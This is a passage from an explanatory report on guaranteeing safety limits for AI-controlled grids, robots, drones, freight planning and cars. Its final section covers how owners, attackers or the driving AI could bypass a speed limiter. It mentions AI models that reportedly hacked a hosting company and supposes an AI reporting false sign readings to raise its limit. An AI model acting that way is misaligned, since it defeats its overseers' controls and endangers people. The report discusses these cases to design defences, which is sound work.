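| Enough charge or warmth left at the end of the day | Penalty in training | Tested in simulation |
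| Voltage on the grid | Penalty in training | Tested in simulation, with some violations |

So the only limits that are certain to hold are those on single devices. Nobody has guaranteed the voltage, which depends on all thousand devices at once. Local filters like the one for the battery would help, but each would need its own share of the line's spare capacity, and somebody would have to work out all thousand shares. The project's other listed result demonstrates that AI data centers could help steady the grid's frequency by adjusting how much power their processors draw. The project does not list a finished gatekeeper among its outputs.

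### Three dips in a minute

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs what followed. (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.)

Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, so a standard automatic routine switched the line back on to check whether the fault had gone. The fault was still there. The routine made three attempts from each end of the line, the first at both ends together, and the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each short circuit within 66 milliseconds, as they should. During each one, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

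The area had many data centers. Computers tolerate voltage dips badly, so data centers have batteries or flywheels that take over at once. Normally, most data centers return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after a set number in a set time, typically three in one minute, they switch to their own power supply until somebody reconnects them by hand. This is a reasonable precaution, because repeated dips suggest that something is wrong with the grid.

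When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, roughly the output of a large power station. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 1.07 times normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it, and nobody else lost power.

The relays, the reclosing routine and the counters all worked as intended. Most of the loss happened because the routine makes several attempts within a minute, while the counters allow only two dips. Neither the line's owner nor a data center could have found the problem by checking only its own equipment.

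A larger loss of data center demand has since occurred. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, a line failed mechanically on July 22, 2026, and relays correctly disconnected it. Data centers then dropped 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage and caused other data centers to drop another 1,099 MW. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two drops. It brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes. In the 2024 event, the data centers had mostly reacted to the same dips rather than to each other's drops in demand.

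### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, the same kind of chain reaction, but with power plants instead of data centers, blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators found no single cause, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the grid operators' association, ENTSO-E. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the panel's 472-page final report in detail.

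In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network. The rest took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
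|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, 208 MW of smaller ones reduce output or disconnect, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
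| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

By then, plants with a combined output of more than 2.5 GW had gone offline within about 78 seconds. Digital Substation reports that 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal lost power. Restoring power took up to 16 hours.

The trouble here began with voltage, although losing power stations normally lowers the frequency. The plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, as the battery did when it absorbed 15 kilovars. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose and the next plant disconnected.

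Several rules contributed, and most of them make sense individually:

- Plants disconnect when the voltage is too high, because it could damage them.
- Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. This is simple and predictable, but when they cut output at 12:32, they also absorbed less, just as the voltage was rising.
- Operators switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier because the swings had pulled the voltage too *low*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, states that only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.
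- Automatic load shedding cuts off customers when the frequency falls. It worked as designed in both countries and could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers also tends to raise the voltage, as the events in Virginia showed.

The blackout is only partly an example of correct devices failing together, because some devices behaved incorrectly. The panel found that relays disconnected some plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than required. But enforcing every existing rule might not have prevented the blackout. Spain allowed the voltage on this network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some plants had to stay connected only up to 435, so a plant could disconnect at that voltage while both it and the grid were within their rules.

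### Why proofs about devices don't add up

In an invented example, three solar plants each absorb enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 3 kilovolts. They disconnect above 435, 437 and 440 kilovolts respectively. The voltage is at 434 when a small disturbance raises it to 436. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 439. This exceeds the second plant's limit, so it disconnects too and the voltage reaches 442. The third plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 445.

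Suppose each of the three plants has a machine-checked proof that it never stays connected when the voltage is above its limit. The proofs are valid, and the plants behave as proved throughout the collapse. Each plant's assume-guarantee contract requires it to supply power, on the assumption that the voltage is in its normal range. A contract counts as satisfied when its assumption fails, as with the car sliding down an icy hill, so every contract on the grid can be satisfied during a blackout.

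Contracts combine into a guarantee for the whole grid only if the devices' promises together keep every device's assumptions true. One way to repair the example is to have all three plants promise to stay connected up to 440 kilovolts, so that the disturbance ends at 436. In general, the gap between the grid's highest normal voltage and the voltage at which the first plant disconnects must be large enough to absorb the loss of the most important plant. Spain's rules allowed that gap to be zero. The panel recommends that Spain keep to the European maximum of 420 kilovolts, that plants adjust reactive power in response to the voltage, and that reactors switch automatically. Its simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, whereas heavier spinning generators, a popular remedy, would not have.

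A proof about the whole grid would have to find a set $S$ of safe states with this property:

$$\forall x \in S,\;\; \forall u \in A(x),\;\; \forall w \in W:\quad f(x,u,w) \in S$$

Here $x$ is the state of the entire grid. $A(x)$ contains every *combination* of actions that the filters, relays and counters allow in that state, $W$ contains the disturbances the grid should survive, and $f$ is the physics that determines the next state. If the property holds, the grid never leaves $S$. A proof about one battery covers one component of $u$ and takes the others as given, so two filters that are each correct can together produce 432 V.

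Each symbol is hard to specify. The physics in $f$ has to include voltage, reactive power and changes within seconds. The DC method of Venzke and colleagues leaves out voltage, and the networks of Giraud and colleagues assume a steady state, so neither could describe the 78 seconds in Spain. For $W$, operators usually plan for the loss of any single line or generator, which does not cover six short circuits on the same line in 82 seconds. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) uses neural-network verification methods to calculate provable bounds for a version of optimal power flow that includes single losses, again with the DC simplification.

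$A(x)$ may be the hardest, because nobody knows all the settings. In Spain, relays did not match the rules, and small rooftop solar systems were largely invisible to the grid operators. Data from two manufacturers showed that many of these solar systems had disconnected as the voltage rose. In Virginia, NERC learned about the dip counters from the data centers' owners after the event.

When thousands of devices are copies of one another, their quirks don't average out. Power Magazine points out that data-center builders reuse the same designs from site to site, so equipment at different sites disconnects at the same time. This would also happen with a million batteries running the same AI model behind the same type of filter. SAGEflex trained a separate network for each device, but all of them responded to the same prices, and without the voltage penalty they sold at the same time.

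Writing the missing promises into the rules for connecting to the grid is a more modest goal than a proof for the whole grid. A "ride-through" requirement obliges a device to stay connected during brief dips or spikes of a stated size, and the grid operator must keep disturbances within that size. NERC's standards have so far placed no such obligation on data centers in the United States. In July 2026, six days before the 3,800 MW loss, federal regulators ordered NERC to write the first binding standards for data centers by the end of the year. PJM expects the ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

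## What can be guaranteed about warehouse robots, delivery drones and freight?

In logistics, as in power grids, limits on a single machine are much easier to guarantee than properties of the whole network. A device can stop a robot arm before a person reaches it, but someone must define fairness before it's possible to check automatically whether a delivery network treats its customers fairly.

### Robots that work near people

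Many industrial robots work behind fences. A warehouse or factory that removes the fence can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows down or stops if that distance becomes too short. The rule for the distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to IBF Solutions, its content is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations, which appeared in a new edition as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the specification:

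$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a robot arm moves toward a person at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The last column shows the same robot at half that speed, when it takes 0.2 seconds to stop. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from the specification, and the other numbers are invented.

| Term | What it covers | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.75 m/s |
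|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s until it has stopped | 80 cm | 48 cm |
| $S_r$ | The robot moves on until it reacts | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| $S_s$ | The robot moves on while braking | 30 cm | 7.5 cm |
| $C$ | An arm reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 5 cm | 5 cm |
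| $S_p$ | Required distance | 150 cm | 88 cm |

The braking condition applies here too, except that the obstacle is also moving. The operator can set a fixed distance based on the worst case or let the robot recalculate the distance continuously. If the robot recalculates, it can keep working slowly while someone is a meter away. Below 41 cm it has to stand still, because even a very slow robot needs that much room to cover its reaction time and the distances in the last two rows of the table. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which safety zones that changed size with speed shortened a sorting task by 10 percent.

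The formula ensures that the robot has stopped by the time a walking person reaches it, but the person can still bump into the stationary robot. The formula does not cover running. Someone running at 3 m/s covers the 150 cm in half a second and reaches the robot before it stops.

The parts that enforce the distance are separate from the program that plans the robot's movements. A laser scanner, a ceiling camera or a pressure-sensitive floor detects the person, and a safety controller triggers the stop. Engineers grade each safety function from performance level a to e by how rarely it may fail dangerously. *More safety for humans and machines*, published by the sensor manufacturer SICK, explains that the old standard often required level d for everything, while the new one sets a level for each function according to the risk. Level d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours,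 and the target for the computer on a European train is a thousand times stricter.

A scanner treats anything that comes close as a person, so the robot also stops for a passing delivery cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from objects, and their cameras detected a person up to 4 meters away. This would save time, but clothes and helmets hide body heat, and a robot that mistakes a person for a cart would keep too short a distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people and set the robot's speed. The guarantee then depends on the networks, a problem that collision guards in cars also have.

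Legged robots need a different fallback. When an arm loses power, its brakes can hold it in place. A two-legged robot balances by constantly moving, so it falls if a safety controller cuts the power. A robot 1.7 meters tall could land on anything within about 1.7 meters, which would increase the required distance in the example from 1.5 to 3.2 meters. The controller could instead leave the power on while the robot stops and crouches. But then the program that keeps the robot balanced, which may be a neural network, becomes part of the fallback and has to be as trustworthy as the scanner.

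### Where a drone has to turn back

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a drone must not cross. It may keep the drone inside an approved area or outside a forbidden one, such as an airport. A device that intervenes only when the drone reaches the boundary is too late, because the drone can't stop instantly and its measured position may be wrong.

*Safeguard*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA prototype that handles this with three boundaries. The drone first reaches the "warning" boundary, where the autopilot gets a chance to turn back. If the drone reaches the "terminate" boundary, the device ends the flight, for example by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. The "hard" boundary, some way beyond that, is the actual limit. The warning and terminate boundaries move inward and outward as the drone's speed changes.

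If the device cuts the motors at height $h$, the drone falls for $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds while it continues forward. Ignoring wind and air resistance, the terminate boundary has to be at least this far from the hard one:

$$d = v\left(\tau + \sqrt{2h/g}\right) + e$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed, $\tau$ is the device's reaction time, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $e$ is the largest position error. At a height of 30 meters, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and an error of 3 meters, a drone needs about 24 meters at 8 m/s and about 8 meters at 2 m/s. If it might veer to either side, a corridor 40 meters wide would leave it no room to fly at 8 m/s and a strip about 23 meters wide at 2 m/s.

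Wind can carry a falling drone farther, especially under a parachute. To account for this, Young and colleagues considered assuming the worst wind in the forecast or forbidding takeoff above a certain wind speed. A geofence protects only people outside it. Anyone under the drone when the motors stop is still in danger, so safety depends as much on the choice of area as on keeping the drone inside it.

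Safeguard is a Simplex design with its own hardware, so it keeps working if the autopilot fails. Because buildings can block or reflect GPS signals, it also uses a second positioning system based on ground transmitters. In one series of test flights, a drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard only recorded what it would have done, with no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, a drone flew at 8 m/s toward a forbidden intersection on NASA's campus and turned back at the warning boundary three times. When the researchers simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the intersection. These are good results for a prototype, but they come from a few flights at one site, and the researchers still had to improve the estimate of how far a drone travels after flight termination.

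### What NASA has proved

Young and colleagues used PVS, a proof assistant, to verify the part of Safeguard that detects boundary violations. This revealed awkward boundary shapes that the software had to handle, and showed that even checking whether a drone is inside a polygon is tricky.

One way to check whether a drone is inside a fence is to count the turns an observer at its position would make while watching somebody walk once around the fence. The observer makes one full turn, or four quarter turns, if the drone is inside, and the turns cancel out to zero if it is outside. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues found a point just outside a fence for which exact arithmetic gives 0 and a computer's rounded arithmetic gives 4. That point is only about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ units from the fence, so any safety margin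 would cover it. But rounding can also make the count wrong for one edge of the fence when the drone is far away. Researchers have conjectured that errors from different edges then cancel out, but Moscato and colleagues knew of no proof.

Their solution is to change every test in the program. Where the original asks whether a number $x$ is at least zero, the new version uses a bound $r$ on the rounding error:

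- if $x \ge r$, the answer is yes;
- if $x < -r$, the answer is no;
- otherwise, the program returns a warning.

They verified that the resulting C code either gives the same answer as exact arithmetic or issues a warning. They also had to assume that zero turns always means "outside", because proving it directly would have required formalizing some deep facts about closed curves. They did prove the method equivalent to another one.

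This work belongs to PolyCARP, a NASA software library. ICAROUS, a larger NASA package for small drones, uses it to keep a drone inside its area and away from obstacles, as Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle explain in *The MINERVA Software Development Process*. Another NASA library, DAIDALUS, warns of approaching aircraft and suggests maneuvers. NASA proved in PVS that, if neither aircraft maneuvers, an alert about a coming loss of safe separation does not disappear before they are closest. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding is a concern here too. DAIDALUS can also warn only about aircraft that the drone's sensors or radio have detected.

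Proofs usually cover only some of what could go wrong in flight. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers had a proof that the monitors' C code was correct, but they relied on randomized tests and measurements to show that it would not crash or use too much time or memory.

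### A standard for guarding software nobody can certify

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is an industry standard for using Simplex designs in aircraft. It covers aircraft that contain a "complex function", such as a machine-learning autopilot, that can't be certified by conventional methods. A monitor can switch control from this function to a trusted fallback, which the standard calls the "recovery function".

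*ASTM F3269*, an account of the draft by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes two requirements that determine how much the design can guarantee. The trusted parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. There must also be a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe in every situation in which it is to operate. The aircraft is not allowed to fly where either is missing, so a delivery drone whose only recovery function is an immediate landing would be barred from routes over a lake or a crowd.

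Manufacturers derive requirements from the standard and verify them by "acceptable engineering practices", which need not include a mathematical proof. A person may also act as the recovery function. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes test aircraft with neural-network flight control, where a safety pilot takes over if the aircraft leaves its permitted limits. That works well for testing, but a company with a thousand delivery drones could not give each one its own pilot.

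### Why DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones

DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones would not take off in restricted zones around airports, prisons and other sensitive sites unless DJI unlocked them. On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced these zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can ignore (DJI, 2025). It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier, and DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that the remaining countries followed from November 2025.

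DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never required geofencing. DJI's zones also didn't always match the official ones, and a pilot with instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, which took hours or days according to DroneDJ. Rescue teams faced the same delay, although DroneXL (2025) notes that DJI had no documented case of it causing a death. DJI's policy head, Adam Welsh, added that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", since people could bypass it by disabling GPS.

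His predecessor Brendan Schulman disagreed, citing "substantial evidence" that geofencing had improved safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). DJI argued that authorities can now identify drones by the radio signal they broadcast, but pilots can switch it off on models under 250 grams. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to buy their own defenses against drones.

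A few days before the change, a small DJI drone hit and damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The old geofence failed to prevent this collision, which critics often mention. The pilot later received 14 days in prison and a fine of $156,000.

Welsh is right about bad actors, but Schulman was mainly concerned with careless pilots, whom a geofence does stop. DJI also claims that the geofence was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce rules, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that refuses to take off. DJI's complaint about mismatched zones is much stronger. The geofence enforced the company's version of the rules instead of the law, and exceptions went through a slow manual process. Drones that accepted digitally signed permits from the FAA could have avoided most of the delay while still enforcing the restrictions.

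### US rules for drones beyond the pilot's sight

The current rules, Part 107, require most commercial drones to stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the operator has an individual waiver (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). Some companies have approvals for routine flights out of sight, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make such flights routine. Drones would stay below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The final rule missed a deadline of February 1, 2026, set by presidential order. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under White House review in early December, with a legal deadline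 of December 7.

The proposal's most disputed provision, according to DroneXL (2026), would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft taking off or landing at airports, and aircraft in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Where the rule applies, an assume-guarantee contract could include the assumption that aircraft not broadcasting their position will avoid the drone. That would make the drone's guarantee much easier to prove, but a pilot in a small plane would have to spot the drone.

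### Checking a freight plan

An AI that plans freight decides which shipments go on which truck, when they leave and what to spend. Several of the rules it must follow can be written as simple sums. Let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if shipment $i$ travels on truck $k$ and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Condition | What the check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Load | $\sum_i w_i x_{ik} \le W_k$: the weights on a truck add up to no more than its maximum | The declared weights are correct |
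| Hazardous goods | $x_{ik} + x_{jk} \le 1$: two shipments that react with each other never share a truck | Senders have declared what is in the boxes |
| Working hours | $t_k + D \le T$: planned driving time plus an allowance for delay stays within the legal maximum | Delays are no longer than $D$ |
| Spending | Money spent, money reserved and the new order add up to no more than the budget | Every order passes through the check |

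Finding a good plan is hard. There are about $10^{260}$ ways to put 200 shipments on 20 trucks. But a computer can check one plan for forbidden pairs by looking at fewer than 20,000 pairs of shipments. A gate can therefore check the plan directly, as it can with a speed limit, without a proof from the AI.

The rule on working hours also has to hold on the road. In the EU, a truck driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, but can't take it in the middle of a motorway. A driver who has been driving for four hours and is 40 minutes from the next parking area has to stop at the one beside the road now. The condition, with times in hours, is

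$$t_{\text{driven}} + t_{\text{to next parking}} \le 4.5$$

The condition must hold whenever the driver passes a place to park. It is like the braking condition, but for time instead of distance, and it fails if the next parking area is full.

Spending caps can fail in a different way, because orders that are each within the budget can exceed it together. For example, if two purchasing agents share a budget of 10,000 euros and both see the full balance at the same moment, each can place an order for 6,000. The gate can prevent this by reserving the money for one order before it checks the next. The travel agent's Airlock avoids the problem as long as all payments go through it.

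ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a public programme with a budget of £59 million, has funded work on checking AI decisions of this kind. It also funded the SAGEflex project on household batteries. One of its calls sought teams to apply a "gatekeeper" for AI to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA has since changed its strategy and cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organization for the machine-learning part. Its current call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. SAGEflex's simulated results concern electricity, so they provide little evidence of how well a gatekeeper would check freight plans.

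### Fairness and resilience

Suppose a van has eight hours to serve a city and some remote villages, with 40 orders from each. A delivery takes 10 minutes in the city and 30 in the villages, so the van can't complete them all. Here are three definitions of a fair plan, with invented numbers:

| Definition | City deliveries | Village deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as many customers as possible | 40 | 2 |
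| Spend equal time on city and villages | 24 | 8 |
| Make an equal number of deliveries to each | 12 | 12 |

A machine could check any of these exactly, but they conflict, and choosing between them isn't a mathematical question. Somebody with authority has to make that choice, and people in the villages may well object to it. Once the choice is in a formula, the AI will also follow it in cases nobody considered, such as a day when all the village orders are for medicine.

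Resilience is hard to specify for another reason. As with a power grid, it is hard to list every possible disturbance. "Hospitals still receive their supplies if any one of our ten warehouses closes" is a precise requirement, and a computer can test a plan against all ten cases. It can also easily test the 120 cases in which three warehouses close. But these tests cover only the listed closures, and a strike, a flood or a software fault might close all ten warehouses.

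Guarantees made by separate companies may not all hold at the same time either. Two retailers could each prove that, if they lost their main warehouse, they could cope by renting the same 500 spaces in a third company's building. Both proofs would be correct, but if a flood closed both main warehouses, only one of the retailers would get the space.

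## Can the constraint be removed or bypassed?

The proofs so far assume that the limiter stays in the car and runs the program that the engineers verified. If somebody removes the limiter, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that car. The threat could come from an owner who dislikes the limit, an outside attacker or the driving AI itself, and each can reach different parts of the car:

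| | The limiter | Its inputs | Its software updates | Motor and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Can open or replace it | Can alter the sensors | Can refuse them or install unofficial ones | Can rewire or replace them |
| Outside attacker | Usually only over a network | Can send false data | Can break into the manufacturer | Usually only through the car's computers |
| Driving AI | Only if they share a computer or network | Controls any input it produces, such as sign readings | Only if it can write or send them | Only if some route bypasses the limiter |

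### Owners

The owner has the most access to the system and plenty of time to tamper with it. In December 2014, police in New South Wales read the engine computers of 264 trucks and found that 33, or one in eight, had tampered speed limiters, according to Trucksales' *NSW* (2014). The police inspected nearly 10,000 trucks that week, so if they read the computers of only the most suspicious ones, the share among all trucks was lower. Chain of Responsibility Online (2017) reports a truck that could reach 159 km/h, at which it would have about two and a half times as much energy in a crash as at the 100 km/h limit for such trucks.

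Owner Driver describes a case in which police alleged that somebody had altered a part that supplies a truck's limiter with its speed reading, which let the truck reach 113 km/h. The limiter may have been working correctly. If it was set to 100 km/h, its reading must have been about 12 percent too low. An error margin of 1 km/h doesn't help here, because engineers choose the margin for a sensor that nobody has sabotaged. A second measurement, such as the speed from satellite positioning, would reveal the difference, and the owner would then have to falsify both.

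Australian law also forbids possessing tampering devices. NHVR's *Transport boss convicted of speed limiter tampering* (2021), from the country's heavy vehicle regulator, describes the conviction of a company owner who had a laptop with tampering software. The penalties can be small. A company that reprogrammed four trucks to disable their emission limits was fined $3,000, although it also had to spend over $32,000 on repairs (NHVR, 2021).

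*ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance study of electronic logging devices, which record how long truck drivers have been driving. Companies that tampered with the devices had higher crash rates, but the tampering may not be the cause, since a company that falsifies its drivers' hours may also neglect its trucks' brakes.

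### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers targeted the safety system designed to shut down a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the plant's networks to the safety controllers and installed malware, now known as Triton, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* states that they designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The department charged an employee of a Russian military research institute with taking part.

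The attack failed because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation uncovered the malware. Without those bugs, it might have stayed hidden until an emergency. A proof that the original safety program was correct would not have helped, because the controllers were no longer running that program.

The FBI advises plants to keep safety controllers in locked cabinets and on their own network, and to send data out of them only through a one-way link. The controllers can be reprogrammed only when a physical key switch is in a certain position, and the FBI recommends an alarm whenever the switch is in that position.

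A speed limiter needs more outside contact because it receives requests from the AI and speed limits from a map. It could still accept only numbers in a fixed format through those channels, and accept new software only while a technician turns a key in the car. These restrictions would make it much harder to attack a million cars at once, but they would also prevent the manufacturer from fixing a fault in all of them overnight.

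### The driving AI

The proof covers every request the AI could send to the limiter, so the danger is in anything else the AI can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Engineers therefore shouldn't count on an AI to use only the channel they intended for it. The limiter should have its own processor and speed sensor, and the only connection to the motor should run through the limiter.

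Keeping the AI away from the limiter's inputs is harder. If the driving AI also reads the signs, it can raise the limit without touching the limiter by reporting 50 where the sign shows 30. A separate sign reader or a digitally signed map would prevent this.

### Keys and signatures

Most of the proposed defences depend on secret cryptographic keys, which can be stored in a secure enclave, a separate part of a chip. Other software can use the enclave to sign messages but can't read the keys, so an attacker who takes over the car's main computer can't copy them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the enclaves in Apple's products as an existing example. This protection works only if the chip has no flaws, including deliberate ones. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite an attack in which a tiny extra component hidden in a chip later opens a back door.

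Signed updates prevent the limiter from installing software that doesn't come from the manufacturer. One method, RSA, works as follows with unrealistically small numbers. The manufacturer picks the prime numbers 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. From the two primes it calculates a private number, 27. (The private number times 3 has to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 × 10, and 81 does.) A computer reduces each update to a short fingerprint, say 7. The manufacturer signs it by calculating the remainder of $7^{27}$ after division by 55:

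$$7^{27} \bmod 55 = 28$$

The limiter receives the update with the signature 28 and checks it using only the public numbers:

$$28^{3} \bmod 55 = 7$$

If somebody alters the update, its fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. Forging a new signature requires the number 27, which anyone can work out after factoring 55 into 5 and 11. Real keys are over 600 digits long, and no publicly known method can factor a number that long in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

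A valid signature shows that somebody used the manufacturer's key, but the update may still be harmful, because a supplier can sign it without noticing malware in it. The Department of Justice alleges that between 2012 and 2014, Russian intelligence officers broke into suppliers of industrial control software and hid malware in their legitimate updates. It says this and other methods put malware on more than 17,000 devices.

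The limiter could also require a proof that new software keeps the car within the speed limit, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. It would then reject an update that let the car speed, even if the update had a valid signature. The limiter's specification and proof checker would need stronger protection than the rest of its software, because an attacker who could replace either would no longer have to prove that an update keeps the car within the limit.

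### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a device prove to another party elsewhere what software it runs. That party sends the device a random number. Protected hardware in the device takes a fingerprint of the software, signs it together with the number and sends back the result. Because the number is new each time, the device can't reuse an answer from before somebody changed its software.

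The attestation answer can be trusted only if the signing key is still secret and the fingerprint covers all the software that matters. A fingerprint taken only when a controller starts up could have missed Triton, which changed the safety controllers' program in their working memory. Attestation also can't show that the software is correct or that the speed reading is true.

It also does not show that the limiter is still connected to the motor. An owner could leave the limiter in the car, where it would keep giving correct answers, and wire the AI directly to the motor. To prevent this, the motor's electronics could accept only commands that the limiter has signed. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest something similar for the processors that run AI, which would stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. The owner would then have to replace the motor's electronics as well, which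 is possible but more expensive.

### Devices that disable themselves

An attacker with physical access to the device may try to open it and extract its keys. To detect this, tamper sensors can measure temperature, pressure, acceleration and electric or magnetic fields. If the readings suggest an attack, the device erases its keys and may also blow a fuse that makes it permanently unusable. The risk of ending up with a broken device makes the attack less attractive.

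This works only if the sensors notice every possible attack. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof of this but list it as an open problem. They also acknowledge that a device that disables itself when attacked "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector", meaning that somebody can attack it just to disable it. In a car, a hot day or a deep pothole might also trigger the sensors.

Once the sensors are triggered, the car needs a fallback. Letting it drive on without the limiter would allow an owner to speed by triggering the sensors deliberately. Stopping it from driving would let a vandal strand it, and anyone who found a way to trigger the sensors remotely could strand a whole fleet. A compromise is to let the car finish its trip at low speed under a simple backup limiter that needs no keys. The petrochemical plant was also vulnerable to forced stops. Its emergency shutdowns protected it from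 Triton, but an attacker who only wanted to stop production could have used them to do so.

### Limits that no software can change

Robin Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues for physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips because of the current, so nobody can trick it by changing the software.

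Young's case for hardware starts from two limits on software. The first is that an AI may be unable to check quickly whether it has understood its instructions consistently. If $n$ terms each have two possible meanings, there are $2^n$ combinations, and Young proves that a simplified version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With 20 ambiguous terms, though, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations.

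The second limit is that a specification $I$ can't capture everything about an ambiguous concept $O$, such as harm:

$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about what counts as harm, and $I(O;I)$ is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The inequality holds only if the specification leaves some cases open, which is plausible for "do no harm" but not for "at most 50 km/h". So neither result is much of an objection to a speed contract. The better argument for physical bounds is that attackers can change software.

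For a car, the bound could be a motor and gears that can't push it beyond 130 km/h on a level road. This would keep a hacked car from reaching 200 km/h, but like a fixed truck limiter, it would not enforce lower local limits. Physical bounds are better suited to machines whose limits never change, such as a warehouse robot with a motor too weak to hurt anyone. They protect well against remote attackers and the AI, but an owner can install a stronger motor. Young's conceptual framework is still in development and has not been tested.

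### What if the mathematics fails?

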